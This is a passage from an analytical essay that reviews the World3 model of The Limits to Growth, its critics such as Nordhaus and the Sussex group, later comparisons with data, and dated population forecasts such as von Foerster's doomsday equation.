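| Constant population | Births equal deaths, no other change | Rapid growth in income, then resource depletion |
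| Stabilised | Constant population and capital, plus remedies | No collapse by 2100 |

Technology fails in these runs partly because each improvement happens once while growth continues. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter offsets two doublings of industrial output, which take about twenty years at 7 per cent growth.

The stabilised run works because the team stopped both reinforcing loops, setting births equal to deaths from 1975 and investment equal to depreciation from 1990. The team also cut resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter, moved spending from goods to services, gave priority to food for everyone, protected the soil and made machinery last longer. The resulting population is slightly larger than that of 1970, with more than twice as much food per person and an average income of about $1,800, roughly the European level at the time.

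The team called the sudden halt in population growth an experimental device and admitted it was unrealistic. In a softer version, couples have perfect birth control and want two children on average. Population still grows much larger because of the delays, and people have less food and fewer goods than in the stabilised run. When the team postponed the same policies to 2000, the world used about as many resources in the extra 25 years as it had used from 1975 to 2100 in the earlier version.

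### How long reserves last

The book also contains a much simpler calculation, separate from World3, of how long minerals will last. The usual measure, s, divides known reserves by the current year's use to give the number of years the reserves will last if use stays constant. The team asked how long they would last if use grew.

If use is u now and grows continuously at rate r, the total used after T years is u(e^(rT) − 1)/r. The reserves are s × u. Setting the two equal gives e^(rT) = rs + 1, so

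T = ln(rs + 1)/r

The book's table takes its aluminium figures from the US Bureau of Mines. Known reserves were 1.17 billion tons, enough for 100 years at constant use, and the average projection for growth in use was 6.4 per cent a year. With s = 100 and r = 0.064, the formula gives ln(7.4)/0.064, or about 31 years. With five times the reserves, s = 500, it gives ln(33)/0.064, or about 55 years. Both results match the table. For known reserves, the bureau's low and high growth projections of 5.1 and 7.7 per cent would give about 35 and 28 years, so the answer does not change much within that range.

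The formula also reproduces 16 of the table's 19 rows to within about a year. For cobalt it gives 65 years instead of the printed 60, and for mercury 11 instead of 13. In Dartmouth's online edition, the platinum metals last 13 years at constant use but 47 years if use grows, which is impossible. A figure of 130 years would produce the other numbers in that row, so the printed figure is probably missing a zero. These errors do not affect the argument. The table also gives gold nine years, which probably explains the 1981 date that *Forbes* later cited in criticizing the book.

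When consumption grows fast, new discoveries delay exhaustion only a little. Each doubling of a large reserve extends its life by roughly the time consumption takes to double, about 11 years for aluminium. This is the strongest part of the team's case because, given the growth rate, it depends only on arithmetic.

One weakness of the formula is that it takes known reserves as given. Known reserves are the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so they increase when companies explore and when prices rise. The fivefold column crudely allows for this. But the formula leaves out prices, so it doesn't account for people using less of a scarce metal, recycling it or replacing it with another as it becomes more expensive.

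The team knew this and built a more detailed model of a resource like chromium, which included ore grades, mining technology, costs, prices and substitution. Chromium reserves would last 420 years at constant use and 95 years if use kept growing at 2.6 per cent a year. In the detailed model they lasted about 125 years. Use grew at first, then rising prices made consumers economise and switch to other metals, and mining gradually stopped with about 5 per cent of the original supply left. Doubling the reserves added only 20 years. Under the team's assumptions about how quickly costs would rise, prices and substitution extended the supply but did not remove the limit.

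If use falls by 1 per cent a year instead of growing, all future use adds up to 100 times the present year's use, so a mineral with the same 100-year reserve as aluminium would never run out. Whether minerals become scarce depends less on the size of the reserves than on whether demand keeps rising, which the formula cannot predict.

### The Sussex reruns

The Sussex group, from the university's Science Policy Research Unit, published its audit in 1973 as *Thinking about the Future* in Britain and *Models of Doom* in the United States. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, a critical essay by eoinaldo from 2026, summarises the work of two of the group's members, the mathematical physicist Sam Cole and the mathematician Robert Curnow.

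The critics first objected to the data. Cole found that the only real figures in World2 seemed to be the world's population in 1900 and in 1970. World3 had about three times as many equations, but Cole thought the data behind them were no better. The World3 team often used figures for many countries in a single year to infer how one society would change over time. For example, its evidence that births fall as income rises came from comparing poor and rich countries, which does not show that births will fall in a poor country as it grows richer.

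The team acknowledged that it had to guess in some places. For example, it had very little global evidence on how pollution affects life expectancy. It drew several possible curves, tried each in the model and found that the choice did not change the general outcome. It then chose a curve on which ten times as much pollution has almost no effect and a hundred times as much has a large one. The team argued that the feedback loops matter more than the exact numbers, and that changing the numbers could move the date of a collapse but would not prevent it.

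Cole and Curnow, by contrast, found that the models were very sensitive to the chosen parameters and that the results depended on assumptions that led to collapse. The models also contained no process by which people adapted in time to prevent collapse, and splitting the world into rich and poor regions gave inconsistent results. Both sides could be right about their own tests, because the team mostly changed numbers within a fixed structure, while its critics doubted the structure itself, especially the lack of adaptation. Changing the numbers in a model can't show how much a kind of response matters if the model leaves it out.

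One rerun changed only the starting date, from 1900 to 1850, and the model collapsed around 1970. The essay links this result to Forrester's guesses, so the model was probably World2. The essay also credits the writer Kevin Kelly with a similar point about World3, that a run starting in 1600 or 1800 would collapse about a century later.

How damaging this is depends on the starting values. The equations don't depend on the date, except for the dates when the team switched policies on. Starting the model in 1850 with the conditions of 1900 would therefore shift the whole run back fifty years, and a collapse in the 2020s would become one in the 1970s. That would be weak evidence against the model. If a tester used realistic values for 1850 and still got a collapse in 1970, the equations would be wrong about the late nineteenth century.

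The team could reasonably answer that it had built World3 for an industrial world. Donella Meadows accepted that the model could not simulate the world from the Industrial Revolution through to whatever comes after it. But the team also used relationships estimated from the decades before 1970 to describe the next 130 years. If those relationships fail fifty years before the starting date, readers need a reason to trust them for a much longer period after it. The same concern applies to feedback models of AI progress, which researchers can also start in the past.

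Creative Computing reports that Dennis Meadows answered doubts about the numbers differently, arguing that they were good because the model matched actual trends from 1900 to 1970. The match shows that the equations can produce steady growth, but it does not test the equations that govern resource depletion, severe pollution or land shortage, because the world had not reached those conditions by 1970. Many models without any limits would have fitted the same smooth curves.

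In the American edition of the Sussex book, the Meadows team replied that much of the disagreement came from different views of humanity's place in nature, and that they saw no objective way to settle them. That may be true of the broader argument, but it does not answer the rerun from 1850, which tested whether the equations fit the past.

### The economists and Forrester

Economists approached the models with a rival theory of growth. Nordhaus published a long critique of World2 in the *Economic Journal* in 1973, and explained his objections more plainly in an interview for *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974). He said Forrester had made up relationships without checking them against existing research, and compared this to announcing a cure for cancer based on a computer model with no data. He did not deny that population, pollution and resources were serious problems.

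Nordhaus had three main criticisms of the assumptions:

- Population grows faster as people become richer, although nearly every study had found the reverse.
- Technology does not improve, although output per unit of labour, capital, land and resources had risen by 1.5 to 3 per cent a year for a century.
- Scarcity has no effect on prices, an omission that the *New York Times* reviewers had also attacked.

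He then built a simplified version of World2 and changed some of these assumptions. In the new version, people became richer than ever before when population stayed constant or declined slightly. Robert Solow, a leading growth theorist at MIT, also argued in 1973 that Forrester's assumptions determined his results, and singled out the same link between income and population.

The population criticism does not fit World3 very well, although Nordhaus thought it did. In *The Limits to Growth*, desired family size falls as industrial output per person rises, then increases slightly at the highest incomes. Population can still grow faster as income rises, because death rates fall too. In the standard run, the birth rate declines gradually up to 1970 while the death rate falls more quickly. A critic who looks only at how income relates to births, or only at how it relates to population growth,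 will misunderstand the model.

In a 1974 reply to Nordhaus, Forrester and his colleagues Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass argued that he had misinterpreted World2 by analysing its parts separately, when its behaviour came from their interaction. Nordhaus had portrayed Forrester as a follower of Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued around 1800 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Forrester accepted the label and accused Nordhaus of misunderstanding Malthus.

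Critics of the *Economic Journal* allege that it refused to let Forrester respond. Resilience, which sides with Forrester, writes that the reply appeared in a lesser-known journal and attracted little notice.

The published World3 runs also cast doubt on how far Nordhaus's result applies. When the Meadows team held population constant and changed nothing else, income rose quickly and then collapsed as resources ran out. Slower population growth was enough to prevent collapse in Nordhaus's simplified World2 but not in World3, so the result depends on what else the modeller assumes about industry and resources.

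His criticism of how World3 handled technology was stronger, though exaggerated. World3 did include new high-yield crops, and the team tested recycling, pollution control and better harvests. But the model had no general tendency for technology to improve. The team explained that it could not combine birth control pills and oil rigs in one variable because they affect different parts of the world system. That is a fair reason for treating each technology separately, but it does not explain why most of the improvements in the runs happen once and then stop.

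World3 has no price system, but it does have a physical counterpart to rising costs, because mining takes more capital as resources run down. This higher cost takes investment away from the rest of industry but does not lead companies to replace scarce materials. The team therefore left out substitution, the response that economists considered most important.

Forrester and economists distrusted each other. In an interview that Solow quoted, Forrester said he kept social scientists off his problem-solving teams because they "always want to get to the bottom of a particular problem", while he wanted to study how problems interact. His *World Dynamics* had 13 references, none to an economist. In his interview with Oltmans, Forrester compared the reviews of the two books to those of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had complained that most of his reviewers misunderstood his work or would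 not face the issues.

Hecox quotes Forrester as having more confidence in his model than in any other available to him and hoping that people with a better one would present it in equal detail. Nordhaus preferred small models that he could understand, and told Oltmans that with 43 nonlinear relationships "you don't have a prayer of understanding what you've built". He and the economist James Tobin fitted models of one or two equations to American data. Solow discussed exhaustible resources in an address to the American Economic Association in December 1973, and economists went on to build growth models that included them.

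### How the rival growth model works

Nordhaus's 1992 paper sets out such a model and shows where the two sides disagree. In the model, output depends on technology and four inputs. A 1 per cent increase in labour raises output by 0.6 per cent, in capital by 0.2 per cent, and in either land or natural resources by 0.1 per cent.

Suppose land is fixed, capital grows in line with output, population grows by n per cent a year and resource use shrinks by m per cent a year. Output per person then rises if technology improves by more than 0.2n + 0.1m per cent a year. If population grows by 2 per cent and resource use shrinks by 1 per cent, that threshold is 0.5 per cent. Nordhaus cited a historical rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent, so in this model scarce resources slow growth slightly but do not stop it.

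The optimistic result also depends on an assumption, because the model keeps the weight of resources in output at 0.1 however scarce they become. Nordhaus pointed out that this weight can change. If resources are hard to replace with capital or labour, the weight of the slowest-growing input moves towards 1. The improvement in technology required in the example would then rise towards 3 per cent a year, the top of the historical range.

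Whether scarcity is a minor cost or a serious barrier therefore depends largely on how easily people can substitute one input for another. The Meadows team built very little substitution into World3, while the simple version of the economists' model allows a lot. The models alone can't show which assumption is right, but evidence about particular materials can help.

Myrtveit (2005), in *The World Model Controversy*, concludes that the two sides disagreed about facts, theories, principles and values at once, which helps to explain why neither persuaded the other. They were closer than they thought on the factual question of whether births fall as income rises. But they also disagreed about whether a large model built partly on guesses is better than no model, and more data would not have resolved that question of method.

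### What Nordhaus conceded in 1992

The Meadows team published an updated book, *Beyond the Limits*, in 1992. Nordhaus called its model "Lethal Model 2" because he found so little difference from the first. By examining the program, which the team supplied, he identified seven changes:

- Erosion destroys farmland faster, cutting its average lifetime from 6,000 years to 1,000.
- Land is slightly more productive.
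- Industry uses fewer resources per unit of output.
- Society can invest in pollution control.
- Birth rates are lower.
- Families want fewer children.
- Health services have a larger effect on life expectancy.

Most of these changes make collapse less likely, but the new baseline still produced a collapse. In the simulation, food per person peaked in 1994 and fell by 40 per cent over the next three decades. Industrial output per person peaked around 2010 and fell to about 5 per cent of that peak by 2100. Population grew until about 2035, then fell by more than half by 2100.

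Nordhaus also criticised the team's proposal for a sustainable world with a target of $350 of industrial output per person a year. The team said this would provide roughly the material comforts of Europe in 1990. Nordhaus put average output per person in the rich countries at $20,170 and said the proposal would give everyone the living standards of Somalia or Chad.

Dennis Meadows replied to Nordhaus that the figure was for consumer goods, in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus recalculated on that basis and got about $1,900 of total output per person in 1990 prices, which made the team's figure too low by a factor of 11 instead of 58. He also said he could not find a variable for consumer goods in the model. The reply removed most of the error but also confirmed that readers could not tell what the model's main economic quantity meant.

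Nordhaus was more willing to accept limits to growth than his title suggests. He thought technology and markets could keep mineral scarcity from slowing growth much, but that markets could not solve environmental problems by themselves. He described a newer view among environmental economists and scientists that growth might be limited in one of two other ways. Industrial waste might exceed what the planet can tolerate and become extremely expensive to reduce, or governments might lack the will or skill to control pollution even when the cost was modest. He warned against dismissing ecological concerns because earlier alarms had been false.

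This was a change of emphasis more than a reversal. He had already told Oltmans that prices could not protect clean air and water, which nobody owns. He still expected the damage to be small, and put the cost of greenhouse warming, or of policies against it, at between 0 and 2 per cent of world income in the mid-twenty-first century. But he now saw pollution as a more serious possible limit than minerals. That brought his view closer to the run with doubled resources than to the standard run, on which much of the early debate had focused.

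### Were the runs predictions?

The Meadows team repeatedly denied that it was predicting the future. It wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction" and that the exact timing of events in the standard run had no meaning. It left the vertical scales off its graphs and kept the dates vague so that readers would focus on the shape of the curves. The Club of Rome also said in its commentary that the project was not meant as futurology.

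Yet the team warned of limits within a hundred years and added that "the most probable result will be a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industry. Near the end of the book, it used the phrase "most probable result" again, about a decision to let things take their course. After the standard run, the team wrote that without major change in the present system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". Dennis Meadows told the press, "We are certainly going to stop growing," according to Creative Computing.

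The team explained the difference with the example of a thrown ball. Anyone can say that it will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting its height and landing place takes precise measurements. The team claimed to know the general course of the world's future in this way, but not the dates or quantities. That is still a prediction, though a vague one. The comparison makes it sound safer than it was, because people have seen countless thrown balls fall and nobody had seen a world economy reach its limits.

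"Most probable" is also hard to justify from the model. Each World3 run follows fixed equations to a single outcome, and the team did not estimate how likely its assumptions were, so the runs could not supply a probability of collapse. In the 1992 book, the team reported that overshoot and collapse had been by far the most frequent outcome in thousands of runs. But the team had chosen which runs to make, and a different set of assumptions about technology or substitution would have given a different count. "Most probable" expressed the team's own judgment, which the model had helped to form.

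The team also weakened its own main message by writing that the model was valid only up to the point in each run where growth ends and collapse begins, because people would surely change their behaviour once population and income started to fall. On that reading, World3 could support the claim that growth would end, but gave much weaker support for how steep or deep the decline would be, which was the most alarming part of the message.

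Critics and defenders have both used the ambiguity. Nordhaus told Oltmans that the team predicted lower living standards by 2050 than in the 1970s, and mass starvation or a pollution catastrophe by 2070, which gave the runs a precision the team had disclaimed. Others claimed that the book had predicted collapse before 2000, which Turner (2008) shows to be false. In Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dire Warning*, Drew Jones, who uses models to teach policymakers about climate change, says that calling the book a forecast was an easy way to label it wrong and dismiss it. Among its defenders, the environmental scientist Johan Rockström praised Dennis Meadows at an event for the book's fiftieth anniversary for always stressing that he was not making predictions, and in the same speech called the world's present course "a pathway to disaster".

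The main conclusion can fairly be read as a conditional projection that, without major change in society, growth will end before 2072, probably in a sharp decline. The condition is the weak point, because the team never said how much change would count as major. World3 already includes falling birth rates and the switch from goods to services as countries grow richer, so a critic could fairly say that these don't count. A large shift to recycling would be harder to classify.

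For this reason, the book would not automatically be wrong if living standards kept rising after 2030. An economic collapse would not automatically confirm it either, since a war or epidemic could be the cause. The curves before the turning point allow a better test, because the team vouched for World3 over that period and its runs imply different paths for food, industry, resources and pollution, although these stay close together for decades.

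## World3 compared with fifty years of data

Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, compared the runs in *The Limits to Growth* with a full set of later statistics, more than thirty years after the book appeared. He found no earlier study that had done so, and suspected that false claims that the book had predicted a collapse before 2000 had persuaded people there was nothing left to check. Two other research projects have since repeated the comparison, and the three disagree about which run the world has been following.

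### The standard run in 2000

Turner, then at Australia's national research agency, collected data for 1970 to 2000. He left out the earlier years because the Meadows team had used them to set up the model. He compared the data with the standard run, the stabilised run and a run he called "comprehensive technology", which combines all the technical remedies and ends in collapse late in the twenty-first century.

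The table shows the percentage by which each run was above or below the observed figure in 2000. A range means that Turner had more than one estimate of the observed figure.

| Variable | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | +15 | +5 | −30 |
| Death rate | +40 | −10 | 0 |
| Resources left | −25 to −5 | 0 to +30 | −10 to +20 |
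| Services per person | −5 to +30 | +35 to +80 | +45 to +90 |
| Food per person | −5 | +100 | +25 |
| Industrial output per person | +5 | +35 | +10 |
| Pollution | +15 | −55 | −55 |

The standard run matched the data most closely overall. The other two runs had far more food and services than people actually got, and less than half the pollution.

But the match is weaker than it looks. The standard run got population right because its birth and death rates were both too high and the errors cancelled out. Turner also compared how fast each quantity was changing in 2000, allowing an error of up to 50 per cent. The standard run's error exceeded that limit for the death rate, resources and pollution, and for services on some measures. These rates of change matter more than the levels for judging whether growth is about to end.

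*Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) extended most of the data to 2010 and again found that the standard run fit best. In that run, industrial output per person starts to fall sharply in about 2015, death rates rise from about 2020, and population falls by roughly half a billion a decade from about 2030. The original team had refused to date its curves, but Turner did. His industrial data stopped in 2007, before the financial crisis, and he took the slower growth in them as consistent with an approaching peak.

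He also looked for the cause of the modelled collapse in the real economy. In World3 this is the rising share of capital that goes into extracting resources. Turner estimated the share for oil from the energy return on investment, the energy that producers obtain for each unit of energy they spend. If mining machinery uses about as much energy per unit of capital as other machinery, then

share of capital in extraction ≈ 1 / energy return

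Recent estimates of the energy return were between 10 and 20, which gives a share of 5 to 10 per cent. This agrees with the flat part of World3's curve, where the share is 5 per cent until about half the resources are gone. But the model's collapse comes from the steep part, where the share reaches 50 per cent once only 30 per cent of the resources remain, and no data on the world economy cover that range.

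### Stand-ins for what nobody can measure

Turner could take population and food supply from United Nations statistics, but he had to choose measurable stand-ins for quantities that nobody publishes, such as the world's total pollution and the fraction of its resources still in the ground. For services he used electricity consumption and literacy. For resources he assumed that metals would not run short and counted only energy, with a low and a high estimate of the original supply. These estimates put the share left in 2000 at between 76 and 91 per cent. The other two runs fell at least partly inside this range, but the standard run, in which resource depletion causes the collapse, fell below it.

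Turner measured pollution as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air above a starting level of 300 parts per million (ppm), because World3 sets pollution at zero in 1900. On this measure pollution grew by a factor of 2.7 between 1970 and 2000, compared with more than three in the standard run. The result depends on the starting level. Turner's figures imply a concentration of about 326 ppm in 1970, and it was about 370 ppm in 2000. Measured from the pre-industrial level of 280 ppm, pollution only doubled, and the standard run looks much too high.

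Carbon dioxide is also an odd stand-in for the toxic substances that World3 was meant to represent. It comes mainly from burning fuel, so it can keep rising while toxic releases from factories and farms fall. Turner chose it because it spreads around the globe, lasts a long time and has a reliable record, which few other pollutants have.

*The Limits to Growth* forecast a carbon dioxide concentration of 380 ppm in 2000, and eoinaldo calls the recorded 370 ppm remarkably close. The forecast was good for its time, with an error of less than 3 per cent of the total. But most of that total was already in the air in 1970. The book implied a rise of about 54 ppm over the thirty years, which overstated the actual rise of about 44 ppm by more than a fifth. The forecast also provides little evidence about World3, because the team made it outside the model by extending trends in fuel use.

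### Four runs that had barely separated

Gaya Herrington made the next comparison, first in a 2020 Harvard thesis written under the name Branderhorst, then in a 2021 journal article. She used the 2004 version of World3, which added measures of human welfare and ecological footprint, meaning people's demand on land and sea. She also included the run with doubled resources, which ends in a pollution collapse. Turner directed the thesis, so the check was not fully independent, but it did not confirm his result.

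Herrington compared ten variables with data from 1990 onwards, using several proxies for those that were hard to measure. She counted a run as a closest fit if it did better than the others and stayed within limits of 20 per cent for the level, 20 per cent for the average error over the period and 50 per cent for the rate of change. Runs could tie. The comprehensive-technology run was a closest fit seven times, the doubled-resources run six times, the standard run four times and the stabilised run three times. For two variables, no run qualified.

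She had expected the standard run to fit best. When she repeated the exercise with the 1972 version of the model, the standard run was a closest fit for three variables and the technology run for four. In Turner's 2014 comparison, the corresponding counts were six and three.

These counts could easily have been different. For industrial output, Herrington accepted two runs whose rates of change were 62 and 64 per cent off, because their levels matched the data well. The results also depended heavily on which data she used to represent a variable. The standard run's pollution was 59 per cent above the data when she used carbon dioxide and 20 per cent below when she used plastic.

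She acknowledged the main problem, which is that the four runs hardly differ before 2020. Her data mostly ended between 2016 and 2018, and she warned that a few more years could change or even reverse the result. She nevertheless called the close match with all four runs a testament to the model's accuracy. The match shows that World3 gets the general direction of growth right. But if the data fit a run that ends in collapse about as well as one that avoids it, we can't use them to judge which ending to expect.

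Herrington also suggested that the tie between the two leading runs might mean that the rich will experience the technology run's milder decline and the poor the pollution collapse. That is a reasonable worry about inequality, but the tie isn't evidence for it, because World3 doesn't distinguish rich from poor and the two runs tied because their curves had not yet diverged.

### Refitting the model

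Turner and Herrington left the model's settings alone. Nebel, Kling and colleagues, a team at TH Köln, a university of applied sciences in Germany, changed them to fit the data in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, published online in late 2023. They chose 35 parameters for their program to adjust and eight data series for the model to match. The program began with the doubled-resources run, changed one parameter at a time, kept whichever value gave the smallest error, and repeated the process until the error stopped shrinking.

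The measure of error was the normalised root mean square deviation. For each year, it takes the gap between model and data and squares it. It then averages the squares, takes the square root, and divides by the average of the data:

error = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of data

Suppose the data for three years are 4, 5 and 7 and the model gives 4, 5 and 6. The squared gaps are 0, 0 and 1, their average is 0.33, and the square root of that average is 0.58. Dividing by the data's average of 5.33 gives an error of 0.11, so the model typically misses by about 11 per cent of the data's average.

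The team then combined the eight errors into one total, with more weight on the data it considered more accurate.

| Variable | Weight | Error, original run | Error, refitted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.0 | 0.0213 | 0.0183 |
| Food per person | 0.7 | 1.0589 | 1.1079 |
| Human welfare | 0.7 | 0.0890 | 0.1783 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.7 | 0.4622 | 0.3425 |
| Industrial output | 0.5 | 0.8062 | 0.4740 |
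| Pollution | 0.5 | 0.6753 | 0.3371 |
| Resources | 0.5 | 0.7027 | 0.7571 |
| Services per person | 0.5 | 0.9289 | 0.6188 |
| **Total** | | **0.3318** | **0.2719** |

The total error fell by 18 per cent. The stated weights and the errors in the table give totals of about 0.34 and 0.28, but the order is the same. Food, human welfare and resources fit worse than before, and the error for welfare doubled. Most of the improvement came from industrial output, pollution and services, three of the four series the team trusted least.

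The errors are also hard to compare with each other because they measure different things. For population, the team compared levels, so an error of 0.02 means the model was typically 2 per cent off. For food, industrial output, pollution, resources and services, the team compared yearly rates of change, because the model and the data use different units. An error of 1.1 for food means the model's typical miss was larger than the average yearly growth in food supply. On these figures, World3 matches the size of the world's population very well and the yearly growth of its food supply very badly.

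Some of the fitted values make no sense in the real world. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1. The time needed to develop land for cities and industry fell from ten years to about six months, and the delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. The average life of industrial capital rose from 2 years to 15, but the starting value may be a mistake in the table, since 2 years is very short for factories and machines. A program that can adjust 35 numbers to match eight fairly smooth series can reduce the error without making the model more realistic.

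The team also scored the refitted model on the same fifty years of data they had fitted it to. A stricter test would fit the parameters to data up to, say, 2000 and measure the error after that.

Resource depletion causes the collapse in the refitted run, as it does in the standard run. The collapse comes between 2024 and 2030, and pollution peaks about fifty years later than in the standard run. Nebel and colleagues repeated the fitting with different starting values and weights and got overshoot and collapse each time. This agreement is limited evidence for the result, because every version kept the equations that produce the collapse. The team acknowledged that its fit is "only valid for the rising edge" of the curves and that readers cannot rely on the timing of the peak.

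On their measure, the original standard run also fitted slightly better than the doubled-resources run, whose total error was 0.3474. Herrington had found the reverse. The team concluded that the world lies somewhere between the two runs.

### Why a good early fit cannot reveal a later turn

A simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and grow at 5 per cent a year. One grows exponentially and has no limit. The other follows a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first but slows down as it approaches a ceiling, here set at 100. After t years they stand at

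exponential: e^(0.05t)

logistic: 100 / (1 + 99e^(−0.05t))

After 30 years the first curve is at 4.5 and the second at 4.3. After 100 years they are at 148 and 60. An observer with 30 years of data could not tell which curve was right, because the gap of about 3 per cent is much smaller than the errors in most global statistics. With Turner's tolerance of 20 per cent, the observer would have to wait 61 years.

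The height of the ceiling is just as hard to estimate from the early data. With a ceiling of 1,000 instead of 100, the logistic curve would reach 4.47 after 30 years instead of 4.33. A third quantity could follow the logistic curve for 60 years and then collapse, and the two would be indistinguishable until then. Anyone who fits a curve to progress in AI faces the same difficulty.

World3 is more complicated than either curve, but it has the same problem. In the standard run, extraction becomes costly only after about half the resources are gone, and even by Turner's low estimate, 76 per cent remained in 2000. A version of World3 in which extraction never became more expensive would have produced the same curves up to that year, so it would have matched his data equally well. The pollution mechanism is also untested. In the model, pollution has to reach 40 times its 1970 level before it shortens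 lives by 10 per cent, and Turner's proxy for pollution had reached 2.7 times the 1970 level.

Turner's best reply is that World3 has to match eight connected quantities at once. A serious error in one part should spread to the others, so agreement across the whole model means more than agreement with a single curve. This fair argument gives some support to the model's account of growth. It gives less support to the account of collapse, because the parts of the model that cause collapse had barely begun to operate. The errors in births and deaths also show that mistakes can cancel out instead of spreading. None of the three projects compared World3 with a plain extrapolation of 1970 trends, which would have shown how much the feedback loops add.

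Turner acknowledged in 2008 that his method could not provide full confirmation, which would need either the collapse itself or evidence, gathered in advance, that the model's thresholds were accurate. His later work on oil was an attempt to gather such evidence.

### The claim that the book was right

Much of this caution was missing from public accounts of the findings. In 2012 Scientific American's *Apocalypse Soon* reported that some researchers thought the model's prediction of collapse might be on target. The University of Melbourne's *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, a summary of Turner's 2014 paper, said that the book's forecasts "are accurate, 40 years on". Turner encouraged such readings in the abstract of his 2012 update, *On the cusp of global collapse*, which put global collapse at about 2015.

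Eoin McLaughlin, in a 2026 essay published under the name eoinaldo, thinks this misses why the book lasted. In his view, people stopped judging World3 as a forecasting model and began to value it as a "moral narrative" about limits and excess. He points to a recent article in *Lancet Planetary Health* that reproduces the book's scenarios without commenting on whether the model is valid. Economists believe they won the argument long ago, and systems modellers believe the data have vindicated them, so neither group sees much reason to talk to the other.

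McLaughlin's account fits part of the book's audience but not the studies themselves. Herrington did end her thesis by arguing that people should ask whether they want to follow the technology run, not whether the world is following it. But Turner, Herrington and the Köln team all treated World3 as something that data could count against, and Herrington reported a result that went against her own hypothesis. She also complained, fairly, that none of the critics she discussed had published a comparison of World3's runs with recent data, though that would have been an obvious way to show that the model was wrong.

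McLaughlin also doubts that facts can settle the dispute, because the two sides see the world differently. That may be true of the argument about whether growth is desirable, but facts can settle the dispute about the dates, one of which has already passed.

### Has industrial output turned down?

In 2014 the Australian economist John Quiggin saw that Turner had made a testable claim, and he challenged anyone to back it. Quiggin (2015), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, reposted the challenge, asking whether anyone would join Turner in predicting that world industrial output per person would fall by 5 per cent or more in or about 2015 and then decline steeply. He promised to admit he was wrong in 2016 if the downturn came.

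The projected fall in industrial output per person did not come. World manufacturing grew by nearly 3 per cent in 2024, according to United Nations figures summarised in *Global Industrial Trends and Europe’s Position* (2026) by EFFRA, a European association for manufacturing research. Population was growing by a little under 1 per cent a year, so output per person rose. Business Report's *Global manufacturing in Q2 2025* (2025) puts growth at 1.1 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, the fifth quarterly rise in a row.

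Growth continued in 2026. International Monetary Fund economists Gweder and Silungwe estimated that world industrial production rose 0.5 per cent in the first quarter, with growth in every region (*Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1*, 2026). A survey of companies in S&P Global's *Global PMI shows sustained manufacturing growth surge, but future optimism fades* (2026) found that the second quarter was the strongest for factories since 2021. Output rose again in July, though more slowly, and companies were worried about tariffs, wars and energy prices.

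Some other indicators did change direction. Nebel and colleagues noted that the world's death rate rose in 2020, when Turner had expected an increase to begin, for the first time since 1964. They also found declines in human welfare from 2019 and in education from 2021. But the Covid-19 pandemic explains a sudden rise in deaths in 2020 much better than a shortage of capital for health care and farming does, and World3 does not model pandemics. The team said that the model cannot reproduce short-term events of this kind.

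Turner's date was therefore wrong by more than a decade. This doesn't refute the 1972 book, which gave no such date, but it does count against predicting a collapse in 2015 from a good fit up to 2010. Turner had already shown how easily the date could move. When he assumed that new technology would keep extraction cheap for longer, industry dipped slightly in about 2015, recovered, and then collapsed more steeply in about 2030. When he repeated other researchers' test of changing three industrial parameters by 10 per cent from 1970 onwards, output per person stayed level for decades before it declined. He took both results as evidence that collapse is hard to avoid in World3, but they are also evidence that nobody can get a reliable date from the model.

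The forecasts that remain open can still fail, provided that people agree on the test beforehand.

| Forecast | What should happen | When to judge it | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's reading of the standard run | Industrial output per person falls sharply from about 2015 | 2020 | Wrong |
| Turner's run with cheaper extraction | Rapid fall from about 2030, population falls from about 2035 | 2035 for output, 2045 for population | Open |
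| Nebel and colleagues' refitted run | Collapse between 2024 and 2030 | 2035 | Open, with no downturn yet |
| Herrington's two closest runs | Industry, food and welfare decline within three decades | 2050 | Open |
| *The Limits to Growth* | Growth ends within a hundred years | 2072 | Open |

The most useful figure is world industrial output per person. Quiggin's threshold of 5 per cent is reasonable, but output also fell in the financial crisis and in 2020 and then recovered, so a fall should last about five years before it counts as a collapse. If output per person is higher in 2035 than in 2025, the refitted run and Turner's delayed collapse will both have failed. If it has dropped by 5 per cent or more by 2030 and is still down in 2035, they will have passed a hard test, as long as the fall had the cause given in the model.

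Before a collapse like the one in the standard run, the share of capital going into mining and energy should rise steadily, because that rise is what causes the collapse. An increase well beyond the 5 to 10 per cent that Turner estimated for oil would be a serious warning, even if industrial output were still growing. If the share stays where it is until 2035, there will be little reason to expect such a collapse soon afterwards, though the pollution collapse in the doubled-resources run would remain possible.

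## Dated warnings about population and resources

The Meadows team left dates off its graphs, which is one reason people still argue about whether it was right. Other warnings about population and resources from the same decades named a year, and all of those years have now arrived. The physicist Heinz von Foerster calculated that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. The biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast mass famine for the 1970s, and in 1980 he bet that five metals would cost more by 1990. Also in 1980, the US government published a forecast for 2000.

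### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They began with a standard description of population growth:

dN/dt = aN

N is the number of people, t is the year and a is the growth rate. If a stays constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assumed that a falls as a population becomes crowded, which gives a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that for humans it rises. People can communicate, they reasoned, so a larger population can cooperate better against the hazards of nature. They therefore made the growth rate depend on N:

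a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Solving the first equation with this growth rate gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

As t approaches the year t₀, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and the population goes to infinity. To find K, k and t₀, the three researchers fitted the curve to 24 estimates of the world's population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

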